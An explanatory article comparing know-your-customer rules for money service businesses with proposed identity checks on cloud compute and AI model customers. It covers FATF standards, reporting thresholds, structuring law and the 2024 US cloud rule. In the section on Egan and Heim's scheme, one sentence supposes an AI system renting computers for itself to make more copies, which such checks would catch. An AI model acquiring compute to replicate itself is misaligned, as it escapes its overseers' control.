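# Know-your-customer rules for money service businesses as a precedent for identity checks on AI models and compute

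## What is know-your-customer screening, and why is it proposed for AI?

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening means establishing and verifying a customer's identity before selling them a service that criminals could abuse. Most countries legally require it of banks and money service businesses, the non-bank firms that send money abroad, exchange currency, cash cheques or sell money orders. Since 2023, companies, researchers and governments have proposed similar checks for AI. Some proposals cover cloud companies, which rent out the computing power ("compute") that developers need to build AI models, and others cover the developers, who sell access to the finished models. Some developers already ask certain users for proof of identity.

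### Money laundering and customer checks

Money laundering means processing criminal proceeds to hide where they came from. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug money with its takings, so that all of it looks like income from meals. The textbook version has three stages. In placement, the cash enters the financial system. In layering, launderers move the money between accounts and countries so that it can't be traced. In integration, the money returns to the criminal from what looks like a lawful source. Launderers are most likely to be discovered during placement, because large amounts of cash make people suspicious.

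Money service businesses are convenient for criminals who want to get rid of cash. According to the UK government's *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025* (2025), a launderer can hand notes to a money transmitter, who arranges for the same value to reach a recipient anywhere in the world. A launderer can also exchange bulky small notes for a few large ones in another currency, which are easier to carry across a border. Most customers, however, are legitimate. They include migrants sending wages home, tourists changing money, and people on low incomes who cash cheques at a shop because they can't or don't want to use a bank.

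The law requires firms to do more than identify the customer. Under customer due diligence, a firm must identify the customer and verify their identity, find the "beneficial owner" (the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company), learn the purpose of the relationship, and monitor the customer's activity over time. For example, if a trading company wants to send money abroad every month, the transmitter has to learn who owns the company and what it is paying for, and notice if the payments later stop matching that purpose. People often use "KYC" to mean all of this.

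Under the risk-based approach, firms match the strictness of their checks to the risk they have assessed for each customer, instead of checking everyone alike. *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Providing Banking Services to Money Services Businesses*, from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, gives an example, though it concerns the checks that banks make on money service businesses as customers. A bank may need to make only basic checks on a local grocer who cashes pay cheques for shoppers, but may need to do much more for a money transmitter that specialises in wiring funds to high-risk countries.

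### How an international standard becomes national law

These duties are similar across countries because governments base them on the 40 Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The current version dates from February 2012, and the FATF has amended it regularly since, most recently in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). A February 2025 amendment requires countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.

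Each country writes its own rules to fit its legal system, since the Recommendations are not a treaty and do not bind businesses directly. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations set the duties in the United States, and the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 set them in the United Kingdom. National definitions also differ in detail. The IRS, the US tax authority, counts a currency exchanger or cheque casher as a money service business only if it handles more than $1,000 for one person in a day, but it counts a business that transmits money at any amount.

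Peer review gives a non-binding text its force. Officials from other countries examine each country in what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation, which can take up to 18 months. They spend about four months reading the country's laws, then visit to see whether those laws work. According to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* page, the burden of proof lies with the country under review, which has no vote when the members discuss its ratings. The visit now matters more than the reading because the FATF found that having laws on the books was not enough.

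A country that does badly and is slow to improve may end up on a public list. The best known is the "grey list" of countries under "increased monitoring" (FATF, 2026), which means they have promised to fix particular faults by agreed dates. FinCEN's guidance treats transfers to countries with weak controls as a sign of higher risk, so a country's bad reputation can mean closer scrutiny for anybody who sends money there.

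Papua New Guinea shows both how well FATF grey-listing works and where its limits are. According to UNODC, the FATF put the country on the grey list in early 2014, the country passed or amended five laws in 2015, and it came off the list in 2016. The FATF listed it again in February 2026, together with Kuwait, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Passing laws seems to be the quick part of reform. Other countries have since left the list. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported those four removals in October 2026, along with a warning to Vietnam about slow reform.

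In all, 206 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations. The FATF says its standards and evaluations have led governments to pass new laws, but acknowledges that every country still has more to do to put them into effect.

### Why money service businesses rather than banks

Banks are a slightly misleading model for customer checks on AI, though most people who propose such checks have them in mind. A typical bank customer keeps an account for years, with a salary coming in and rent going out, so the bank learns what is normal for that customer and can spot a departure from it. A currency exchange office sees a stranger for two minutes, and the UK government's assessment names this lack of a formal relationship as a reason why such firms struggle to detect unusual patterns. *Money service business money laundering risks*, a handbook for inspectors at HMRC, lists carrying out no checks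 on occasional customers among the common failings of exchange offices. HMRC is the UK tax authority and supervises most of these firms.

An AI developer's customers fall between the two. Many have subscriptions that last for years, but a person can also sign up with an email address and a payment card, use a model for one afternoon and never come back. An afternoon may be long enough to make a harmful request.

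Money service businesses and AI developers also both reach customers through middlemen. Most money service businesses work through a central firm, the "principal", which authorises other businesses, its agents, to serve customers on its behalf. At the end of the 2023/24 financial year, the United Kingdom had 983 registered principals and 28,862 agents, or about 29 agents for each principal. Many agents are high-street shops, so the person who checks a customer's passport often works for a convenience store rather than the company named on the transfer. HMRC warns that principals may not monitor their agents properly. Principals also share little information with one another, so an agent dropped by one can sign up with another. In AI, software companies build products that use a developer's model through an interface called an API, and resellers sell access that they have bought in bulk. The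 developer may know these middlemen well but know nothing about the person using the model.

Money service businesses also vary widely in size, from Fortune 500 companies to "mom and pop" convenience stores, according to FinCEN's guidance. The UK government finds the highest risk of non-compliance among small and medium-sized firms with fewer than five premises, which make up 15% of the sector. These firms run at a loss or make little profit, which tempts them to spend less on compliance or buy it off the shelf. HMRC adds that many of them also run an unregulated business at the same counter, which may distract them from their duties.

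The likeness is weaker here, since the best-known AI developers and cloud companies are among the richest firms in the world and can afford large compliance departments. Resellers and smaller cloud companies are more like the corner shop. Cloud companies also start with more information about their customers than a money changer gets from banknotes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, lists names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers, and the dates and times of access among the data they already collect. But collecting a name doesn't verify it, and a customer with a false name and a working card will get through a system that checks only whether the bill was paid.

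### Two places to check an AI customer

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, distinguishes two points at which somebody could check who is using AI.

Cloud providers are one type of business that could screen customers. Training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and many developers rent these from providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of building their own data centres. A provider that verifies its customers' identities knows who is in a position to train a powerful model. It can also compare customers' stated plans with their actual usage. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a developer that uses far more compute than its stated project requires, which would be suspicious. The provider can make this comparison without reading customers' data because it already measures usage for billing.

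In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that the US government should require cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, partly because providers can cut off rented compute at any moment. Once a chip has left the country, by contrast, its seller can't take it back or decide what the buyer does with it.

A developer that sells access to a finished model could also screen its customers. These customers are using a powerful model rather than building one, and the developer, unlike the cloud provider, can see their questions and the model's answers. BlueDot Impact gives the hypothetical example of a genuine security firm that uses a model to find flaws in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them, and an unknown entity in North Korea that asks for the same help. The requests might look identical, so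 the developer would need to know who is asking to tell them apart. It could ask for an identity document, a statement of the intended use, or evidence that the customer handles dangerous capabilities responsibly.

Identity checks cost money, take time, and may shut out people with an honest purpose. They also tie a verified name to what a person types, which is uncomfortable because many people talk to a chatbot as they would to a therapist. BlueDot Impact replies that such conversations hardly ever need dangerous capabilities, which suggests asking for identity only when someone wants access to those capabilities.

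Checks at both points of control miss anyone who doesn't go through a provider. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to check it, and someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and runs it at home is not a customer of any provider.

### What the proposals are meant to prevent

The proposals respond to different risks, and where a check would help depends on the risk. In 2023, Egan and Heim worried that future highly capable models could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, or let people without expertise design and obtain biological weapons. The developer's check matters most for this kind of misuse, because the attacker only needs an account.

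Checking whether unknown or sanctioned parties are training AI models falls to the cloud provider. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but as Egan and Heim pointed out, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said in remarks that appear in GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars* that the controlled chips sit in American data centres, so the government had to think about closing that route as well. She named "non-state actors" alongside China. A government may also want to know who is training powerful models even when nobody has broken a rule. In an example from Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, from September 2023, a reporting rule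 would give American authorities early warning if a company in the Middle East started building a powerful language model on Amazon's servers.

Developers also worry, partly for commercial reasons, that rivals will copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival with enough accounts can reproduce much of a model's ability by asking it a very large number of questions, without stealing the model itself. A developer that doesn't know who is behind the accounts will struggle to distinguish the rival from a busy legitimate customer.

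### Where the banking comparison came from

The comparison goes back at least to May 2023, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *Governing AI*, a plan for AI regulation (Smith, 2023). Smith described the banking principle as a duty to verify identities, draw up risk profiles and monitor transactions for suspicious activity. He proposed to apply it to AI as "KY3C", which stands for know your cloud, customer and content. Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud on which their models run. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer, whether the developer, cloud operator or application maker, would have to know that customer. Smith also proposed labelling AI-made content so that the public could recognise it, an idea that has little to do with banking.

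Semafor reported that by September 2023, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had also been pressing for similar mechanisms. Critics feared that a careless version could amount to surveillance. Egan and Heim made their own proposal in October, crediting Microsoft and other researchers with the idea. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers.

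It is not obvious that customer checks have succeeded in finance or that they extend naturally to AI, though by 2025 some writers took both for granted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI training, calls customer checks on compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". But after years of regulation, the UK government still rates the risk of money laundering through money service businesses as high. The task is also different for AI, because a cloud company or an AI developer has to recognise a dangerous purpose, while a money changer looks for criminal money. How much of the financial system is worth copying, including its thresholds, tiers, record-keeping and reports to the authorities, depends on how well it has worked for money and how closely the misuse of AI resembles laundering.

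## How does a money service business decide how closely to check a customer?

A money service business considers both how likely a customer is to be laundering money and how large the transaction is. In judging the likelihood, the firm can use anything it knows, such as where the money is going and whether the sender's story makes sense. Once a transaction reaches a threshold set by law, the firm must take certain steps, however harmless the customer seems. A clerk can apply a fixed threshold in seconds, but a criminal can easily keep each transaction below it. The law therefore also tells firms to add related transactions together, and makes it a crime to split a transaction to stay below the threshold.

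### Assessing the business before the customer

The FATF Recommendations start by requiring each country to work out how criminals launder money there and which industries they use, and to share the results with firms. The UK government's 2025 assessment is one example.

Each firm then assesses the risk in what it sells, who buys it, where the money goes and how customers reach it. Two firms in the same industry can have very different levels of risk. The FATF's non-binding 2016 *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for Money or Value Transfer Services* warns against treating all transfer firms as inherently high-risk. A firm's risk also depends on its own controls and on how well the country supervises it.

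The United States applies the same idea in its rule on compliance programmes. The eCFR's *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, the online text of the federal regulations, requires a firm's programme to be "commensurate" with the risks that come from its location and size and from the nature and volume of its services. The firm must write the programme down, put somebody in charge of it, train staff and arrange an independent review, which can be done by any employee except the person who runs the programme. These requirements give a two-person shop a good deal of freedom, but it has to work out for itself what "commensurate" means.

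### The four groups of risk factors

Only after this does the firm look at the individual customer. It considers four groups of factors, which overlap in practice.

Customer risk depends on who the customer is and how they behave. A company is a higher risk if its ownership structure is too complicated for its business or if it takes in a lot of cash. At a remittance counter, behaviour often matters more. A clerk has reason to question a sender who knows almost nothing about the recipient, reads instructions from a phone or has travelled past several nearer branches.

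To judge country risk, firms look at corruption, sanctions, terrorism and the quality of controls in the countries at both ends of the transfer. The FATF's public lists are a convenient source for this. The FATF calls for enhanced due diligence on customers from the few countries on its "call for action" list, such as North Korea, but not on those from countries on its grey list. Firms that treat every grey-listed country as off limits therefore go further than the standard requires.

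Product risk depends on what the service lets a customer do. A service that pays out large sums in cash within minutes is more useful to a launderer than one that pays small sums into a named bank account. A service that accepts money from unknown third parties is riskier still, because the customer may have no connection with the funds.

The last group, delivery channel, covers whether the customer reaches the firm in person, through an app or through an agent. Staff don't meet a customer who uses an app, and an agent may care more about commission than about checks.

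The FATF gives no formula for combining these factors, so many firms build a scoring system. For example, a firm might give each group of factors one to three points, then apply standard checks to totals of up to eight and enhanced checks above that. In a simple sum, however, three low scores can hide a high one. A customer who scores three for country risk and one for everything else totals six, and gets only standard checks even if the money is going to North Korea. Firms therefore need overrides for cases that the law always treats as high-risk. In its guidelines on risk factors (2021), the European Banking Authority tells firms that their weightings cannot overrule such cases and that profit must not influence the rating.

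### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

The rating leads to one of three levels of due diligence.

At the standard level, the firm takes the customer's name, date of birth and address, and verifies them against a passport or another reliable, independent source. If someone is sending money on another person's behalf, the firm has to identify both and check that the sender has authority to act. For a company, it needs proof that the company exists and the names of the people who run it and of the beneficial owner, which many countries take to mean anyone who holds about a quarter of the shares. The firm must also learn the customer's purpose and monitor later transactions as far as it can, since a customer may come in only once.

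A firm using simplified due diligence still carries out each part of the check but may do less of it. In the FATF's examples, a firm may verify identity later, once the customer's transactions pass a set amount, or update its records less often. It may also infer the purpose from the type of transaction. If a woman sends $150 to her mother every payday, the firm has little need for a written explanation. A firm that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing can't use simplified checks, whatever the sum.

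Enhanced due diligence mostly means asking for evidence of where the money came from, such as payslips or the contract from a house sale. The firm may also ask why the customer is making a particular transfer, require a senior manager to approve the customer, and review later transfers more closely. The FATF always requires enhanced due diligence for foreign "politically exposed persons", who hold or have held prominent public positions in another country, and for their families and close associates, because people in such positions have more opportunity to take bribes.

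American rules for money service businesses don't set out these three levels. The eCFR requires procedures for verifying customers' identities, but it ties most of the compulsory checks to amounts. The 2016 federal rule that makes banks identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers doesn't cover money service businesses. An American remittance firm can still ask a customer for payslips, and a firm with a sensible programme sometimes will, but it decides this from its own assessment of risk. European law describes the levels in much more detail.

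### What the 2025 revision changed

In February 2025, the FATF amended Recommendation 1, which contains the risk-based approach, and replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its standards. The FATF (2025) defines a proportionate measure as one that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk" and effectively reduces that risk. The change in wording is small, since the two words are close to synonyms, and the new duties that came with it probably matter more.

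The revision requires countries to encourage simplified checks and firms to consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk. Supervisors must take into account what a firm has already done to reduce a risk, so that they don't push it into "overcompliance". The FATF thought this necessary because firms have an incentive to check too much. A supervisor can fine a firm for missing a launderer, but nobody fines it for turning away a migrant without a utility bill, so a cautious compliance officer will ask everybody for more documents. The FATF says about 1.4 billion people have no bank account and presents the revision as a way to bring more of them into the financial system.

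Before the revision, the standards also listed remote business, where the customer never visits a branch, as an example of potentially higher risk. They now list it only where the firm has not taken suitable measures against that risk, because remote business has become normal and digital identity systems can make it safer. A remittance app with good identity checks therefore no longer has to treat all its customers as potentially higher risk because they are remote.

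The FATF distinguishes "lower" risk, which justifies simplified measures, from "low" risk, which can justify an exemption from a requirement. The FATF warns that the 2016 guidance for transfer firms does not reflect any of these changes.

### The thresholds

The FATF sets two main thresholds for customers who have no continuing relationship with a firm. Occasional transactions generally require full customer due diligence above $15,000 or €15,000. For transfers, countries may set the threshold no higher than $1,000 or €1,000. Below that threshold, the payment still carries the names of the sender and recipient, but the firm need not verify them unless it is suspicious. The higher threshold matters mainly to currency exchangers, since remittance firms deal in transfers. The FATF left the lower threshold unchanged when it revised its standard on payment information in June 2025.

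The United States has more thresholds, and each triggers a different duty. In 2024 the European Union adopted a single regulation that will replace national rules and apply directly in every member state from July 2027.

| Where | Activity | Amount | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Occasional transaction | More than $15,000 or €15,000 | Full due diligence |
| FATF | Occasional transfer | More than $1,000 or €1,000 | Verify the sender |
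| US | Exchanging currency or cashing cheques | More than $1,000 for one person in a day | The business counts as a money service business |
| US | Transmitting money | Any amount | The business counts as a money service business |
| US | Exchanging currency | More than $1,000 | Record the customer's details |
| US | Sending a transfer | $3,000 or more | Verify the sender and keep a record |
| US | Selling money orders for cash | $3,000 to $10,000 | Verify the buyer and keep a record |
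| US | Suspicious transaction | $2,000 or more | File a suspicious activity report |
| US | Cash transaction | More than $10,000 in a business day | File a currency transaction report |
| EU, from 2027 | Occasional transfer | €1,000 or more | Full due diligence |
| EU, from 2027 | Occasional cash transaction | €3,000 or more | Identify the customer and verify identity |
| EU, from 2027 | Occasional transaction | €10,000 or more | Full due diligence |

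In the United States, a money service business files a currency transaction report when a customer uses a lot of cash, even if the customer has a good explanation, so the report does not imply wrongdoing. A suspicious activity report requires a reason for suspicion as well as a minimum amount. According to the eCFR, the firm must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or the customer is trying to disguise such money; that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules; that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the firm can find no reasonable explanation; or that somebody is using the firm to facilitate a crime.

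A firm may still voluntarily report suspicious transactions below $2,000. The threshold for mandatory reporting rises to $5,000 when a company that issues money orders or traveller's cheques finds the suspicious pattern while reviewing records of those that have cleared. The issuer sees them only after someone else has dealt with the customer.

Under the eCFR's rules for prepaid cards, a shop that sells someone access to more than $10,000 in prepaid funds in one day must have procedures to verify the buyer's identity and collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number.

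The EU will be stricter than the FATF on most of this. Its general threshold for occasional transactions will fall to €10,000 from the €15,000 in the present directive, and the €3,000 threshold for cash is new. EU law on transfers also lets a firm skip verifying the sender of a transfer of up to €1,000, but only if the customer didn't pay in cash or anonymous electronic money. A remittance counter in Paris therefore has to check the identity of, in effect, every customer who pays in cash, whatever the amount.

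### Changes in the United States in 2025 and 2026

The American threshold for recording transfers remains $3,000. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering it to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and FinCEN proposed the same cut for the travel rule, which requires firms to pass on information about the sender and recipient. They withdrew both proposals with effect from 9 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reported.

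The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some objected that a $250 threshold would burden small institutions and push people who send remittances towards services with less oversight. The second objection is serious, because a customer who switches to an unlicensed money broker no longer appears in the records. Other commenters wanted the existing threshold raised. It dates from 1995, and prices have roughly doubled since then, so inflation has tightened the rule every year.

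FinCEN has lowered reporting thresholds in particular places through temporary orders. In March 2025 it told money service businesses in 30 postal-code areas of California and Texas, near the Mexican border, to file currency transaction reports at $200 instead of $10,000. Firms sued, saying the paperwork would ruin them, and federal courts in both states blocked enforcement against those that sued. When FinCEN renewed the order that September, it raised the threshold to $1,000.

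A later order covered banks and money transmitters in Hennepin and Ramsey counties, Minnesota, from February to August 2026. According to PolicyRisk, which analyses the effects of federal rules, these firms had to report certain payments of $3,000 or more and state whether the funds included money from government contracts or benefit programmes. This requirement suggests the order was aimed at fraud against public programmes, a much narrower target than cash near a border.

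The rules on compliance programmes may change as well. In April 2026, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposed amending them for money service businesses, banks, casinos, insurers and several other kinds of firm. The eCFR text of June 2026 still had the programme rule for money service businesses that was last amended in 2011.

### Adding transactions together

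Aggregation rules determine when a firm must treat several transactions as one. Without them, someone with $12,000 in cash could easily avoid a $10,000 threshold by handing over $6,000 twice.

For currency transaction reports, an American firm must add up a customer's cash transactions from the same business day across all its branches. It totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately. If a customer sends $6,000 in cash from one branch in the morning and $5,000 from another in the afternoon, the firm must report the $11,000 total.

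The duty to aggregate transactions applies only if the firm knows that they are by or for the same person. A firm that takes no names below $3,000 can't tell when four transactions came from one customer. To aggregate properly, it has to identify people below the amount at which the law requires it to. Firms that keep a customer profile from the first transfer can link transactions easily, but a small shop with a paper ledger depends on the clerk to remember repeat customers.

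The record-keeping rule for transfers is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) applies it to "a transmittal of funds in the amount of $3,000 or more". Because "a transmittal" is singular, a firm doesn't automatically have to combine two transfers of $2,000. For suspicious activity reports, however, a pattern of transactions can reach the $2,000 threshold in total, and the rule doesn't require the transactions to fall within one day.

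The FATF and the EU rely on the looser idea of linked transactions. The new EU regulation describes these as transactions with similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a period of time. This test is harder to evade than a one-day total, because a customer can't avoid it just by waiting until the next day. But it is also harder to program into a till, and two firms may reach different conclusions about the same customer.

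### Why splitting is a crime in itself

Customers can still try to avoid aggregation by splitting the money across several days or several firms. American law makes it an offence, called structuring, to arrange cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement, even if the money was obtained legally. The transactions can be in any amounts and at one or more institutions. The statute also covers evasion of certain record-keeping rules, including the one for transfers. It punishes people who help, so a clerk who tells a customer to come back tomorrow with the other half is at risk too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another federal crime or forms part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

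A person can be punished for moving their own money in small amounts to avoid reports, even if the money is lawful. The argument for this is that the reports are useful only if they are reasonably complete, and the people most determined to avoid them are the ones the authorities most want to find. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to prove where the money came from, which is what a launderer has tried to hide.

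*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows that structuring, the offence of splitting transactions to evade a reporting rule, can cover conduct far from the ordinary idea of money laundering. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 in blackjack debt and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

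The government has also enforced the structuring law against people who were not hiding another crime. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize accounts from small businesses whose deposits were repeatedly just under $10,000, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that in most of the cases it sampled the money came from lawful sources. Some owners had ordinary reasons for the pattern, such as an insurance policy that covered only $10,000 in cash. In 2019 Congress barred the agency from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was structuring transactions to hide another crime.

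In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told institutions that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The institution needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid reporting requirements.

### One sender, several amounts

Suppose that a cleaner in Houston sends cash to her brother in Manila through a remittance shop.

She first sends $200 in cash. Federal law doesn't require the shop to verify her identity or keep a record of a transfer this small, but the shop will need her name and the recipient's to pay out the money, and it may ask for identification under its own policy. If nothing looks wrong, simplified checks would suit this transfer. In Paris she would have to show an identity document because she is paying in cash. In a border area covered by the 2025 order, the shop would also have had to report her to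 FinCEN.

Later she sends $3,500. This is above the $3,000 threshold, so the clerk must look at an identity document and record her name, address, document number and the details of the payment. The transfer is also above $2,000, but that matters only if there is suspicion. The shop should notice that she is sending more than 17 times her usual amount. If she explains that her brother has a hospital bill, the clerk may reasonably ask nothing further.

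If the amount is $12,000, the shop must also file a currency transaction report, which requires her taxpayer number or, if she is a foreigner without one, her passport details. The law doesn't require proof of where the money came from, but the shop's own programme probably should, since the sum is large for a cleaner. A contract showing that she has just sold a car would settle most doubts. The shop must still file the report, whatever her explanation. If she hears about the report and asks to send $9,900 instead, the shop has a strong reason to suspect structuring.

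Then she begins sending $2,900 at a time. If she does so four times in one day, the total is $11,600, and the shop must file a currency transaction report if it knows that all four transfers are hers. If she spreads the four transfers over four days, the shop files no currency report, and each transfer is below the $3,000 record-keeping threshold. The shop must then decide whether the pattern is suspicious. Because each transfer is above $2,000, it must file a suspicious activity report, without telling her, if it has reason to think that she is avoiding the record-keeping rule.

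There is fairly good evidence against her. She has already sent $3,500 and watched the clerk copy down her document number, and since then she has stayed $100 below the line. Twelve weekly transfers would total $34,800, more than a cleaner is likely to earn in that time. But $2,900 might be her brother's monthly nursing-home fee. Some remittance firms also let customers send up to $2,999 before asking for more documents, so she may only be following the instructions on the screen. The clerk can learn a lot by asking what the money is for.

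The EU's lower threshold of €1,000 would make this pattern pointless, since a transfer of €2,900 is well above it. In the United States, the withdrawn $250 proposal would have done the same, but it would also have required records on a great many ordinary remittances. Neither would solve the harder case, in which she uses a different company each day. She would still be structuring under American law, but each company would see only one transfer of $2,900 from a woman to her brother.

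## What have governments asked cloud providers to check?

American cloud providers have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities. The US Department of Commerce proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024 but appears never to have finalised the rule. The checks that the government does require come from export controls. They are meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from using advanced AI chips, and apply mainly to data centres abroad. The checks in Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal are much closer to those a bank or remittance firm carries out.

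### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed requiring cloud providers to check a customer, American or foreign, only when the customer's use of AI chips approached a threshold, which would exempt most customers. They measured this use in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single calculations that a chip performs, and suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models were as large. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to consider covering technology companies that train models in their own data centres, though this would probably need new legal authority.

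To estimate a customer's total computation, the provider would multiply the chip-hours it billed by the speed of the chips. Because the total builds up over time, neither side may know at the start whether it will reach the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to land near the threshold, because most use either far less or far more, and anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first. A customer's total can also overstate the size of its model, since trial runs may bring the total to two to four times what the final training run needed.

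The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry. It might have to lower the threshold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and could raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models. An unchanged threshold would cover more developers every year, because the compute used for training was doubling every six to 12 months.

The checks would be familiar to any company that has opened a business bank account. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect names and aliases, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. It would compare all this with government registers, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer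 was subletting it to. An AI system that tried to rent computers for itself, perhaps to make more copies, should fail such a check because no legitimate legal entity would be behind the account.

After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it was running a finished model. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile consists partly of lists, including the US sanctions list, the FATF's list of high-risk countries and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The rest requires judgement. A provider might report a customer because nobody could tell where its money came from, because its directors worked with research institutions in a country of concern, or because it wanted far more compute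 than the most advanced models usually take.

Providers would also have to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules if the government ordered it, and they would need a licence to supply compute above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List. The government could later make access depend on safety practices too. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

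Egan and Heim also foresaw structuring, in which a developer splits a large project into smaller ones, each below the threshold. The developer could spread these over several accounts or providers, just as a remittance customer can use a different company each day. A single provider could look for one customer behind several accounts. To catch a customer who used several providers, the providers would have to share information, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The technique seems unlikely to catch a developer who uses a different shell company for each provider, unless the beneficial owner's name is the same on both lists.

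The scheme would miss some dangerous uses. Some models that could help design chemical or biological weapons take little compute to train, and Egan and Heim left these to other safeguards. They also excluded the compute needed to run a finished model. Someone who rents a few chips to run a downloaded model would stay far below the threshold.

### What a provider can see

A remittance clerk can ask a customer what the money is for but usually can't check the answer. A cloud provider knows somewhat more. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Egan, Heim and others, assessed what providers could find out with 2024 technology.

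| Question about a customer | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with a rigorous process that concentrates on large customers |
| How much compute has the customer used? | Yes |
| Is the customer training a large model or running one? | Probably, if the workload is large |
| What kind of data is the model learning from? | No, unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |
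| Has the customer run a particular safety test? | No, unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |

To tell whether a customer is training an AI model or running one, a provider can look at how the customer has asked for the chips to be connected and, perhaps, at the traffic between them. These methods need more research because a customer could try to disguise the workload.

Providers promise confidentiality, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see customers' data. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that this technology might eventually help oversight by letting a customer prove a particular fact about its work, such as what kind of data it used, without revealing anything else.

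A cloud provider can easily close a customer's account, but it can't find and shut down one dangerous model among the customer's workloads without seeing inside them. It therefore has to rely heavily on knowing who the customer is. If the usage doesn't match what the customer told the provider, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank would about an odd payment.

### The orders of 2021 and 2023

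The US government first took an interest in the identity of cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, and often moved on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), cloud computing in which the customer rents servers and decides what runs on them.

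Commerce asked for public comments that September, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*, but did not propose a rule for more than two years. In the meantime, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also told Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The order provisionally defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

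### The January 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a proposed rule that covered both tasks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) divided the proposal into three parts.

Each provider would run a customer identification programme like those of banks. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) explained that the programme would have to be written and risk-based, and that the provider would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same.

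Providers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that might help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", in the wording given by the National Law Review. Such activity includes denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic.

The third part let Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud services for particular people, or for whole countries, involved in malicious cyber activity. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that Commerce could also grant exemptions. The 2021 order had intended the exemptions for providers that already followed good security practice against abuse.

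Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal set no minimum amount for the identity check, so a foreign student with a free trial account would need one just as a foreign AI company would. Egan and Heim had suggested combining light checks on everybody, under the 2021 order, with full due diligence above their threshold. The proposal included the light checks, but for large training runs it added a report to the government rather than closer scrutiny of the customer.

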